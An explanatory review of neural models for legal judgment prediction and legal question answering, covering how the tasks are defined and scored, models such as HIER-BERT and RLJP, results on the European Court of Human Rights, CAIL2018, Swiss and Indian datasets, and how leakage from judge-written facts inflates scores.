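# Neural models that answer legal questions and predict court judgments: how they work, how well they perform and where they fail

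## The two tasks and how success is measured

Neural models are computer programs that learn patterns from examples, and people in law use them for two tasks. Legal judgment prediction is predicting the outcome of a court case. Legal question answering is answering questions about the law, from bar exam items to lawyers' research queries.

Suppose a warehouse dismisses a forklift driver two weeks after he complained to a supervisor about faulty brakes. The driver sues, saying he was dismissed for complaining. The company says it dismissed him for repeated lateness. The judgment-prediction task is to predict whether the driver will win. One legal question in the case is whether the law protects a worker who reported a danger only to a supervisor, not to a safety regulator. A model could answer that question correctly and still be unable to predict the winner, since the outcome also depends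 on whether the judge believes the company about the lateness. A model could also pick the winner without applying any law, for example by predicting that the driver will lose because most claims of this sort fail.

Some legal theory brings the two tasks closer together. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Holmes, who in 1897 defined the law as a prediction of what courts will do. On that view, a perfect predictor would capture all of the law. In practice, an algorithm can predict votes without being able to answer legal questions. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) describes one that predicts a justice's vote from the other justices' votes in the same case and the court's voting record, with no information about the law or the dispute.

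Practising lawyers mix the two tasks. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that lawyers rarely tell a client simply "win" or "lose", or give a percentage. Instead, lawyers warn that the court may not accept the client's account, and that the law is open to more than one reading and may change.

Legal questions also vary with who is asking. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides users into judges, lawyers and the general public. A lawyer may want precedents on a narrow point, while a member of the public may want to know what a statute means and will often leave out facts that matter. Researchers have relied on exam questions because these come with official answers. An early version of the task used yes/no questions from the Japanese bar exam. The system had to find the relevant articles of the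 Civil Code and then decide whether they made a statement true. Very small details of wording can settle a legal question. *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (Ariai, Mackenzie and Demartini, 2024) describes a contract dispute between two Canadian telecoms companies in which one comma in the English text seemed to allow early cancellation. The equally authoritative French text had no such comma and held the parties to five years.

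### What a judgment contains

A written judgment can be divided into the facts, the reasoning and the outcome. *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2017) includes a short Chinese example. In the facts, the court finds that the defendant was trying to steal the battery from a farm vehicle when the victim noticed, and that he wounded the victim with a knife while escaping. In the reasoning, the court holds that using violence to avoid capture made this a robbery. The outcome is three years in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan. Chinese judgments usually open each part with a stock phrase, so Luo and colleagues could split 60,000 of them into these parts automatically. They then gave the model the facts and had it predict the charge.

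The reasoning rests on statutes, laws passed by a legislature, and on precedents, earlier court decisions that guide later ones. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes civil-law countries such as France, Germany and China, where judges look for the governing rule in legislation, from common-law countries such as the United States and India, where judges follow a statute if its text is clear and otherwise turn to similar earlier cases. The forklift driver's case would probably need both a statute that protects safety complaints and precedents on what counts as one. The difference affects how people build these systems. Luo and colleagues feed their model the text of possibly relevant statutes, whereas the model that Lera and colleagues built for American lawsuits looks up how the most similar earlier cases ended.

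### What the model has to predict

The prediction target varies because courts decide different things. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, so the obvious target is whether the court found a violation. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) starts with that task, then turns to the harder one of predicting which article the state violated. Chinese criminal courts decide the charge, the applicable article of law and the prison term, and the CAIL2018 dataset records all three for more than 2.6 million cases.

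In their survey *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Feng, Li and Ng rank the prison term as the hardest of the usual targets to predict. A defendant guilty of several crimes gets a total somewhere between the longest single term and the sum of them all, and surrendering may reduce it. The prison term is also a quantity, so predicting it is a regression task, while predicting a label is classification. COHUBICOL's *Data-driven*, a glossary of machine-learning terms for lawyers, uses sentence length as its example of regression. Most researchers avoid regression by dividing prison terms into bands and treating each band as a label.

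The US Supreme Court mostly reviews decisions of lower courts, so models predict whether it will affirm or reverse. Some cases don't fit either outcome, because a few start in the Supreme Court and have no lower decision to reverse, and some rulings are mixed. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, code every justice's vote as "reverse", "affirm" or "other". They then count the case as a reversal if the votes to reverse outnumber the votes to affirm, ignoring the "other" votes.

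In civil disputes the model predicts who wins, and here too researchers must decide how to classify the outcomes. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, study the UK Employment Tribunal, where one judgment decides two or three claims on average. They label each claim a win, a loss or "other", which covers outcomes such as an order to submit more evidence. Lera and colleagues add settlement as a separate outcome, since about a third of the lawsuits in their sample end that way, and they count a dismissal on procedural grounds as a loss for the plaintiff. Different labels would have made it a different task and probably produced a different score. A score on a two-way choice also isn't comparable with a score on CAIL2018, where the model must choose among 202 charges.

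"Prediction" itself is an awkward word here. In machine learning, as Medvedeva and McBride explain, to predict is simply to assign a label to an example that the model has not seen before, and the event may be long past. Lawyers mean something that has not happened yet. Two terms keep the exercises separate:

- **Outcome classification** is assigning an outcome to a case from text written after the court decided it.
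- **Forecasting** is predicting an outcome using only what was available before the decision.

In the forklift case, a forecaster would work from the driver's claim and the company's reply, while a classifier would work from the facts section of the tribunal's judgment, written by a judge who had already decided whom to believe. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues point out in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that training a model on older cases and testing it on newer ones is still classification if the text of the newer cases was also written after the decision. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) stresses that researchers need to understand their legal data before they can tell which task it allows. For most courts, the available data allows only classification, because published judgments are plentiful but claim forms, replies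 and case files rarely reach researchers, as Watson and colleagues found with the Employment Tribunal.

### Classifiers and language models

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into a fixed set of labels. Researchers build one from the texts of past cases whose outcomes are known. The program first turns each text into numbers. Older classifiers do this by counting words and short phrases. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar meanings get similar lists, and passes these lists through layers of arithmetic whose multipliers are called weights. During training, the program compares the network's answer for each case with the real outcome and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished classifier gives each label a probability, and researchers test it on cases they kept out of training. Because it can only output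 these labels, it cannot answer a legal question unless someone first turns the question into a choice between fixed options.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People can then give it instructions in ordinary language. To write an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. Because the output is text, the same model can name the likely winner of a case, draft reasons, or explain what a statute requires. It can also serve as a classifier. Watson and colleagues gave DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, a summary of the facts and a short description of the claim, and told it to return exactly one of three words: win, lose or other.

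There are two common ways to fit a language model to a legal task. Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on examples of the task. Chalkidis and colleagues added a new output layer to BERT, an earlier and smaller language model, and trained the two together on human rights cases. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the instruction, the facts and perhaps some worked examples in the input. Prompting with no examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a handful is called few-shot. Watson and colleagues tried both, using five example claims for the few-shot version. The prompt can also include legal documents that a search has just found, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Prompting takes much less work to set up, but a fine-tuned model learns from its training examples how often each outcome occurs in the court in question,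 and a prompted model may lack that information.

### From counting votes to reading cases

People were predicting judgments some sixty years before neural networks were used for the task. In *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (1957), Kort identified the factual elements that the justices had stressed in US Supreme Court cases about the right to a lawyer, such as the defendant's youth. Kort used a formula to give each element a numerical value, then used the values to predict the remaining cases. Cui and colleagues count 26 elements and 28 cases in this early work, with half the cases used for testing. In the 1960s, *Predicting Court Cases Quantitatively* compared three standard statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, built a model from 628 earlier cases and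 compared this approach with the judgment of legal experts. Katz and colleagues later predicted almost two centuries of the court's decisions with a random forest, a method that averages the answers of many simple decision trees. These models took coded variables as input, such as the court a case came from, rather than the text of the case.

Models began to use text in the 2010s, at first by counting words and phrases. Neural classifiers followed from about 2017, mostly for Chinese criminal cases, and Chalkidis and colleagues applied them to English text in 2019. LLMs then made more task formats possible. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, notes that researchers can now set up legal reasoning as classification, ranking or text generation. In 2026 Watson and colleagues still ran phrase-counting classifiers alongside DeepSeek, because researchers can look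 up exactly which phrases pushed a simple model's answer towards a win or a loss.

### Reading a score

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It can be misleading on its own. If 90 of 100 cases are losses, a program that always gives the most common answer, "loss", scores 90%. This score is called the majority baseline, and any claim about a model's accuracy should include it.

Macro-F1 is a stricter measure. It starts from two quantities for each outcome. Precision is the share of the model's "win" answers that really were wins, and recall is the share of real wins that the model found. F1 combines them:

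F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. For the program that always answers "loss", precision on losses is 0.90 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. It finds no wins, so its F1 for wins is 0 and its macro-F1 is about 0.47. A second model that finds six of the ten wins but also labels six losses as wins has the same 90% accuracy, but its macro-F1 is about 0.74.

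| | Accuracy | F1 on losses | F1 on wins | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "loss" | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds 6 of 10 wins, with 6 false alarms | 90% | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Real datasets are also imbalanced, though less so. In the human rights test set of Chalkidis and colleagues, 66% of cases are violations, so always answering "violation" gives 66% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Watson and colleagues chose macro-F1 because under 12% of their claims fall into the "other" group, and a model could get nearly all of those wrong while losing little accuracy. But when an outcome is very rare, a few lucky or unlucky cases can shift the whole macro-F1 score. Some papers instead report micro-F1, which is not interchangeable with macro-F1 because it pools all the answers and so favors the common outcomes.

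The same measures work for legal questions with fixed options, such as multiple-choice exams, but a person or another model has to mark answers written in prose.

Anyone deciding whether to sue or settle also needs to know how far to trust a particular prediction. Calibration measures how closely a model's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of a win should be won. Accuracy does not measure this, because a correct answer counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

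## How a model predicts a judgment from the facts of a case

Chalkidis and colleagues illustrate their work with a case from Kharkiv, Ukraine, in which police officers beat a person for several hours. A forensic examination found that the person had a concussion. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 3 of the Convention, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. A classifier must estimate the probability of a violation from the Court's account of these events.

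The program first extracts the facts section from the judgment and splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "police" is usually one token, while a rarer one like "concussion" may take several. Each token in the fixed vocabulary has its own list of several hundred numbers, called a vector.

An encoder then revises these vectors. In BERT, each layer uses self-attention to mix information from all the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, in proportions that depend on the tokens themselves. After several layers, the vector for "beat" also reflects who did the beating, so it differs from the vector for "beat" in a football report.

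The classifier still needs one vector for the whole document. A common way to get it is a weighted sum:

d = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here hᵢ is the vector of token i and αᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network calculates them with parameters that it learns in training. The output layer multiplies d by a last set of weights to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability:

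p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. If there are several possible outcomes, such as different charges, the layer produces a score for each, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

During training, the usual penalty for each case is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the real outcome. The penalty is about 0.13 when p is 88% and about 2.1 when p is 12%, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The network learns which texts tend to go with which outcomes, and training doesn't require it to look up a legal rule.

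### Judgments that are too long for the encoder

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, but the facts of each case in the test set of Chalkidis and colleagues average 2,588 words. The limit exists partly because self-attention compares every token with every other, so a text five times as long needs about 25 times as many comparisons.

The simplest remedy is to keep the first 512 tokens and drop the rest, which here discards about four-fifths of an average case. When Chalkidis and colleagues tried this with BERT, its macro recall was exactly 50%, the same as a model would get by giving every case the same answer in a two-way choice. Its macro-F1 was below the majority baseline.

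Their solution, HIER-BERT, is a hierarchical model with two stages. BERT first encodes each fact separately as one vector. An average test case has 45 facts of just under 60 words each, so each fact fits easily within BERT's input limit. A weighted sum like the one above then combines the fact vectors into a case vector, which goes to the output layer. In the Kharkiv case, the paragraphs about the beating and the medical examination can now contribute to the prediction wherever they appear in the text.

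HIER-BERT encodes each paragraph of facts separately, so a detail in paragraph 3 cannot change how the model represents paragraph 30. Later versions reduce this problem. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues, 2024) uses a baseline from earlier work that passes the paragraph vectors through two more self-attention layers before combining them, which lets the paragraphs influence one another. The baseline also replaces BERT with Legal-BERT, a version trained on legislation, contracts and court cases (*From Arraignment to Resolution*, 2026). In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, versions with this extra legal training did best at telling violations from non-violations.

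### Scores on human rights cases

Earlier work on this court used a support vector machine (SVM) rather than a neural network. An SVM is a standard classifier that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained SVMs on 584 cases about three articles: the ban on torture, the right to a fair trial and the right to private and family life. Each article had equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The features were counts of the 2,000 most frequent phrases of one to four words, and 30 topics made by grouping similar phrases. The best combination of features gave 79% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

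The section on the circumstances of the case was the most useful part of the judgment for prediction, with about 76% accuracy on its own, compared with 62% for the section on the legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case. They also cautioned that the Court writes the account of the facts itself, and that well over half of the cases had no section on the law.

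Chalkidis and colleagues collected about 11,500 cases, roughly twenty times as many as the earlier study. They trained on 7,100 cases and tested on 2,998 from 2014 to 2018. They also ran a phrase-counting SVM like the earlier one on the new data, which gives a fairer baseline for their models than the earlier 79%.

| Model | Violation or not (macro-F1) | Which articles (micro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 39.7 | – |
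| Phrase counts with an SVM | 71.8 | 50.4 |
| Hierarchical network without BERT | 80.5 | 59.9 |
| HIER-BERT | 82.0 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain came from replacing phrase counts with a neural network. BERT added only 1.5 points on the first task and almost nothing on the second. Part of its small lead may have come from names and places. When Chalkidis and colleagues replaced these with general tags such as "location", HIER-BERT's score fell to 80.1, while the other networks' scores hardly changed.

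Predicting which article was violated is much harder than detecting a violation, and the models do very poorly on rare articles. Of the 66 articles and protocols, 45 never occur in the training cases and another 11 occur in fewer than 50. On those 11, the best network had an F1 of about 11 out of 100. A third task was to predict how important the Court considered each case, on a scale from 1 to 4. Always predicting the most common rating gave a smaller average error than any of the models, but it cannot identify the landmark cases.

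A constant answer can be hard to beat when predicting outcomes too. In *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) trained classifiers for 12 articles on balanced data, then tested them on cases with the real proportion of violations. The classifiers were right 68.83% of the time, while always predicting the most common past outcome for each article was right 86.68% of the time. For the right to a fair trial, 91% of past judgments found a violation, and balanced training removes this information. The classifiers predicted no violation in many cases where the court had found one. O'Sullivan and Beel used phrase counts and averaged word vectors, so their result doesn't show how well hierarchical encoders would do, but Chalkidis and colleagues also used a balanced training set.

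More recent work on this court adds precedents. Santosh and colleagues search the training set for cases similar to the new one, where similarity means that the applicants relied on the same articles. The simplest version mixes two probabilities for each article:

p = λ · p(model) + (1 − λ) · p(similar cases)

The second term depends on how the similar cases ended, with the closest ones counting most, and λ sets the balance. This raised macro-F1 for the violated articles from 64.2 to 66.8. Training the classifier and the search together, so that the network learned how to use the retrieved outcomes, raised it to 69.1. Micro-F1 rose less, from 70.4 to 71.7, so the precedents helped mostly with the less common articles, for which the network had few training examples.

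### From article to charge to prison term

The article, charge and prison term in a Chinese criminal judgment are connected. Judges settle on the article first, derive the charge from it, and then set a term within the range that the law allows. If f stands for the facts, a for the article, c for the charge and t for the term, the probability of a complete judgment is:

p(a, c, t | f) = p(a | f) · p(c | a, f) · p(t | c, a, f)

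The bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an article, 0.95 to the charge given that article, and 0.4 to the term given both. The probability of the complete judgment is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.4, or about 0.34. Three separate classifiers predict each part independently, so they can produce an inconsistent judgment, such as a charge of theft with an article on assault.

Luo and colleagues linked the first two steps in 2017. The criminal law has too many articles for a network to process them all for every case, so a fast SVM first picks the 20 most likely out of 321. Those 20 include about 94% of the articles that the court applied. The network encodes the facts as one vector and uses it to set the attention weights on the articles, so an article's weight can differ from case to case. It combines the weighted articles into a second vector, joins the two vectors and predicts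 the charge.

Macro-F1 on charges rose from 78.9 to 80.5 with the articles. The gain is small, and Luo and colleagues suggest that a network can learn much of the courts' logic from many pairs of facts and charges. When they supplied the articles that the court had actually applied, macro-F1 rose to 95.4. That score is an upper limit, since nobody knows before the judgment which articles the court will apply, but it shows that much of the difficulty in predicting the charge lies in finding the right articles.

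The same network also worked fairly well on text that courts hadn't written. Luo and colleagues had three law students label 100 news reports about crimes. The network's micro-F1 fell from 90 on judgments to 79 on the news reports, while the phrase-counting SVM's fell from 85 to 57. Journalists and courts often use different words for hitting someone. Unlike a program that counts words, a network can still link these words if it gives them similar vectors.

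Later models cover all three steps. TopJudge, from 2018, encodes the facts once and passes information from one subtask to the next through a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses a single language model, T5, to write the article, charge and term one after another. Each piece of the answer becomes part of the input for the next, as in the formula.

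In one example from Huang and colleagues, the model's first step, choosing the article of law, strongly affected the charge and sentence it predicted. A defendant set fire to alcohol in a tea jar and threw it at another person, causing minor burns. The model chose the article on arson, which led it to predict a charge of arson and a term of 36 months. The court had convicted the defendant of intentional injury and imposed 8 months. When the researchers replaced the article with the right one and let the model continue, it predicted the right charge and a term of 6 months.

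The formula is valid for any order of answers, since a joint probability can be split up in any sequence. In practice the order affects the predictions, because the model fixes each answer before predicting the next. Huang and colleagues found that predicting the prison term before the charge worked better than following the judges' order, because a wrong charge harmed the prediction of the term more than a correct one helped it.

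Linking the subtasks helped slightly. With 10,000 training cases, T5's macro-F1 on charges was 0.499 with a separate model for each subtask and 0.512 with the linked version. TopJudge scored 0.335, so the choice of model mattered far more than linking. The advantage of linking shrank as the training data grew.

### What rare charges do to the scores

CAIL2018 is the standard dataset for this task. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, built it from 5.7 million criminal documents on a Chinese government website, and it covers 183 articles and 202 charges. They also ran some simple classifiers on it. Two of the results for charges look very different depending on the measure:

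| Model | Accuracy | Macro precision | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.6% | 37.0% | 21.4% |
| Word counts with an SVM | 94.0% | 73.9% | 56.2% |

A convolutional network, which is a neural network that detects short patterns of words, was right in almost every case but found only about a fifth of the cases for the average charge, a measure called macro recall. This is possible because the ten most common charges make up 79% of the dataset and the ten rarest only 0.12%. A model that recognised the ten most common charges perfectly and missed the other 192 would have 79% accuracy but a macro recall of 10/202, or about 5%. The support vector machine (SVM) made more mistakes overall but was much better on rare charges, so it would serve a defendant with an unusual charge better, though a court that wants to sort routine files might prefer the network.

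Better methods narrowed the gap. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition that used the dataset and drew 601 teams. The team with the best results for charges had a micro-F1 of 0.962 and a macro-F1 of 0.836 on that task, and 0.958 and 0.781 for articles. Teams showed the network rare charges more often during training, or changed the loss function to give those charges more weight. Many also trained several networks and combined their predictions by voting.

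Even the 0.836 figure should be read with caution. If the final test set of 35,922 cases had the same mix as the full dataset, the ten rarest charges together had about 43 cases, or about four each, so a single case could change the recall for one of those charges by 25 percentage points. The dataset also omits every case with more than one defendant and every charge and article with fewer than 30 cases, such as insulting the national flag, although real courts have to decide these cases too.

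### Prison terms

The best competition score for prison terms was 77.70 out of 100, which sounds respectable. The scoring rule is lenient, however. It starts from the difference between the logarithms of the real term t and the predicted term t̂, both in months:

d = |log(t + 1) − log(t̂ + 1)|

A prediction gets full marks if d is at most 0.2. It loses a fifth of the marks for each further 0.2, and gets nothing once d exceeds 1. If the real term is 12 months and the logarithm is natural, a prediction of 10 to 14 months gets full marks, and a prediction of 24 months gets two fifths of the marks.

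*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used the same rule on another set of Chinese cases and also reported stricter measures. Its model scored 75.74 for the total term. It predicted the exact term in 8.6% of cases and came within 20% of it in about 40%. The model received the correct charges as input.

The model predicts a term for each charge separately. Its total is the midpoint between the longest term and the sum of all the terms, up to a limit of 20 years. In one case, a man got into a fight in a bar and later bit a police officer, and the court gave him 12 months for each offence. If the model predicted both terms correctly, its total would be 18 months, halfway between 12 and 24.

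Some errors come more from the data than from the model. Chen and colleagues used the prosecution's accusation as input, which may not mention that the defendant is a repeat offender, although this increases the sentence. Other errors occur because documents express numbers, such as the value of stolen goods, in different ways. Competition teams improved their scores considerably by extracting amounts and ages with hand-written rules and giving them to the network as separate inputs. The training data also contains very few examples of rare circumstances, such as injuring an attacker through excessive self-defence.

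### Swiss and Indian courts

Most datasets from other countries use a simpler label. In *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) published 85,000 cases that the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland decided between 2000 and 2020. The model has to predict whether the court approved or dismissed the request, and a partial success counts as approval. About 50,000 of the cases are in German, 31,000 in French and only 4,000 in Italian (*An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, 2022). Niklaus and colleagues also had to handle texts longer than BERT's 512-token limit, so they tested two versions of BERT that can.

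The usual Indian benchmark, ILDC, has 34,816 Supreme Court judgments from 1947 to 2020. An appeal often contains several claims, and the label is "accept" if at least one succeeds, according to *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022). That study also found that two legal versions of BERT improved after further training on Indian legal texts, so American and European legal language evidently doesn't carry over completely. The task is easier than it sounds because the input can be most of the judgment rather than just the facts, and the end of the document is especially informative. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) therefore limits the input to the facts plus the statutes and precedents involved.

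*NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* (2024) introduced a far larger Indian collection, with 702,945 cases, and added a third label for appeals that succeed in part. It also presented INLegalLlama, an LLM trained further on Indian case texts and then on examples of decisions with explanations. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) reports that INLegalLlama's F1 is about 90%, which isn't comparable with the Strasbourg or Chinese scores.

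### What large language models changed

Researchers who prompt an LLM can simply add the text of an article or similar cases to the input, whereas Luo et al. and Santosh et al. had to design special networks to use such material.

Prompting alone can produce very inaccurate predictions. In *RLJP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, named the right charge in 22.6% of cases and the right article of law in 2.6%. BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, reached 89.1% and 82.8%. An LLM may well identify what the defendant did but still fail to choose, from many similar labels, the one Chinese courts attach to it.

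RLJP, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, gives the LLM explicit rules. Each rule has the form A → C, where A is a combination of conditions and C is an article with a charge or a prison term. For the thief from the first section who wounded his victim while escaping, a rule might look like this:

steals(x) ∧ uses_violence(x) ∧ to_avoid_capture(x) → robbery

An LLM drafts each rule from the relevant article and three past cases with the same outcome. The system then tests the rule on easily confused cases, which have very similar facts but different outcomes. The LLM gets a record of where the rule worked and where it failed, and writes a new version that keeps the successful parts. The system repeats this, always starting from the best version so far, until the rule is accurate enough or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

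For a new case, a fine-tuned BERT first lists the ten most likely labels. The LLM then decides, one label at a time, whether each applies, given the facts, the text of the article and the rule. RLJP predicted 96.0% of charges and 54.7% of prison terms correctly, compared with 89.1% and 40.0% for BERT alone.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without BERT's list of candidates, accuracy on charges fell to 45.6%. When the LLM chose among BERT's ten candidates without the rules, accuracy was 82.4%, lower than that of BERT's first choice. The LLM improved on BERT only when it had both the candidates and the rules. The result on articles is less clear, because the paper gives two accuracies for the full system, 88.1% and 91.3%, and a rival classifier's 91.1% falls between them.

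LLMs can also help a classifier without making the prediction themselves. *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Liang, Ma and Zhu, 2026) uses an LLM to extract the legal elements of a case and to help work out which of them cause which outcomes. The resulting causal graph restricts the classifier's attention weights, which is meant to stop it from relying on words that merely occur alongside a certain judgment.

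A model can also learn to write the court's reasoning as well as predict the result. Huang and colleagues tried this with T5 in 2021. When the model also learned to write the reasoning after its three predictions, its macro-F1 on charges rose from 0.512 to 0.530. When the reasoning came before the prison term, the model predicted the term less accurately because errors in the long text carried over. These scores do not show whether the reasoning explains the prediction.

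### Do LLMs beat fine-tuned classifiers?

The most recent direct comparison, from November 2026, is in *LegalEvolver* (2026), which proposes an LLM agent for judgment prediction. It compares four trained classifiers with six LLMs that received only a prompt, using CAIL2018 and a second Chinese dataset, CMDL. The table gives accuracy for the strongest and the smallest of the LLMs, for BERT, and for Lawformer, an encoder designed for long legal documents.

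| | CAIL2018: article | CAIL2018: charge | CAIL2018: term | CMDL: article | CMDL: charge | CMDL: term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.4% | 19.2% | 81.6% | 79.3% | 20.8% |
| Lawformer, fine-tuned | 78.7% | 73.3% | 20.5% | 79.9% | 75.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen-Max, prompted | 78.8% | 76.4% | 10.5% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 60.9% | 56.9% | 8.7% | 67.5% | 73.6% | 9.0% |

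Without training on the task, Qwen-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matches BERT at predicting charges on CAIL2018 and beats it by four points on CMDL. This is far better than Llama 3's 22.6%. On prison terms, however, Qwen-Max is only about half as accurate as the classifiers. A likely reason is that the classifiers learned from thousands of past prison sentences.

Papers that name the same dataset may test on different selections of its cases. BERT gets 76.4% of CAIL2018 charges right here and 89.1% in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, who used a selection of 82,138 cases with only 42 charges. The simple network of 2018 got 97.6% on the full dataset. Only comparisons within one paper are safe, so RLJP's 96.0% can't be ranked against the scores in *LegalEvolver*, and the lower scores since 2018 don't mean that models have become worse.

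In these Chinese cases, a good prompted LLM is now about as accurate as a fine-tuned classifier at predicting law articles and charges, but clearly worse at predicting prison terms. The strongest evidence for LLMs comes from combined systems such as RLJP, which beat BERT on both charges and terms but relied on BERT to do so. The six LLMs in *LegalEvolver* are all Chinese models and don't include the strongest systems of late 2026, which might do better. Those systems would still need to be much more accurate on prison terms to match the classifiers, and even the best classifier in the comparison gets more than three-quarters of terms wrong.

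## How the written facts and the model's memory give the outcome away

A model can get the answer to a test case from its input or from its training text. Leakage is information in the input that reveals the answer and would not be available in real use, such as a remark in the facts section that a claim "was struck out". Contamination is the presence of test cases or their outcomes in the training text. If that text included a news report of a ruling, the model may produce the right result even if researchers carefully remove leaks from the input.

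Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, give a medical example of leakage. Epic, a US healthcare company, sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis and put its accuracy at 76–83%. An independent evaluation found 63%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. One of the tool's inputs was whether a clinician had prescribed antibiotics, which often means the clinician has already diagnosed sepsis. A judge's account of the facts can give away the outcome in a similar way, since the judge writes it after deciding the case.

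### Facts that a judge has already sorted

Nearly all the scores in the previous section come from facts that a court set out in its judgment. Medvedeva and McBride explain why these facts are not a fair substitute for what the parties knew beforehand. During a case, each side revises its account to answer the other's, and witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. If the two sides disagree, the court decides what happened, and it records only the facts that matter under the legal rules it considers relevant. Medvedeva and McBride quote an earlier study of legal briefs, in which Tippett and colleagues describe the facts in judgments as summaries "tailored for consistency with the decision".

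In the forklift driver's case from the first section, the documents before the hearing are a claim form about faulty brakes and a reply about lateness. A judge who believes the driver might record in the facts section that the company produced no timesheets and that the manager heard about the complaint the day before dismissing him. A judge who believes the company might instead list eleven late arrivals and two written warnings. Most readers could guess who won from either version, even though neither states the outcome.

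The European Court of Human Rights also selects the facts it reports. The Convention sometimes requires states to take active steps to protect people (positive obligations). According to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), the Court may highlight the national authorities' failures when it finds a violation, and their efforts to comply with the Convention when it finds none. It may also pick out facts that make a case look similar to or different from an earlier one.

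Models that use coded variables instead of text can have the same problem. Medvedeva and McBride mention a model for construction disputes that uses the value of the claim as an input. That value could be the sum the claimant first asked for or a sum established during the proceedings, which would not be known at the start. Another system, for cases about the right to a fair trial, requires the user to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority, so the user has to supply part of the decision the system is meant to predict.

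Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023 and found only 12 that clearly used data suitable for forecasting. Those 12 reported accuracies of 56% to 79%, while one paper on French courts that used unsuitable data reported 99%. They conclude that CAIL2018, the Indian ILDC and the standard Strasbourg datasets are little or no help in testing whether a model can predict future judgments.

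That conclusion is about forecasting. A good CAIL2018 score still shows that a network can match a described act to a criminal charge, and Luo and colleagues' network could also do this fairly well for news reports. Problems arise when people use such models to make forecasts. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of ADELE, an academic website that predicts the outcome of Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases from claims that users type in, although its developers had neither trained nor tested it on such text.

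### The same court before and after judgment

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) measured how much difference the source of the facts makes. After accepting an application, the Strasbourg court sometimes publishes a summary of the case based on what the applicant submitted. Such cases are called communicated cases, and their summaries often appear many years before the decision, according to *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues).

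The researchers trained separate models on facts from final judgments and on these early summaries. The best model, a hierarchical BERT like the one in the previous section, had an F1 of 0.92 with the judgments but only 0.64 with the summaries. The court prepares both kinds of document, so differences between how judges and applicants write can't fully explain the drop.

Watson and colleagues point out two possible reasons for the drop. The early summary lacks the clues that a judge leaves when justifying a decision, but it may also lack evidence that properly affected the outcome. It rests on the applicant's version, and the government may not have replied yet. If the forensic report in the Kharkiv case had reached the court only after the summary came out, a model reading the summary would have lacked real evidence of a beating. The experiment can't show how much of the 28-point drop comes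 from each cause.

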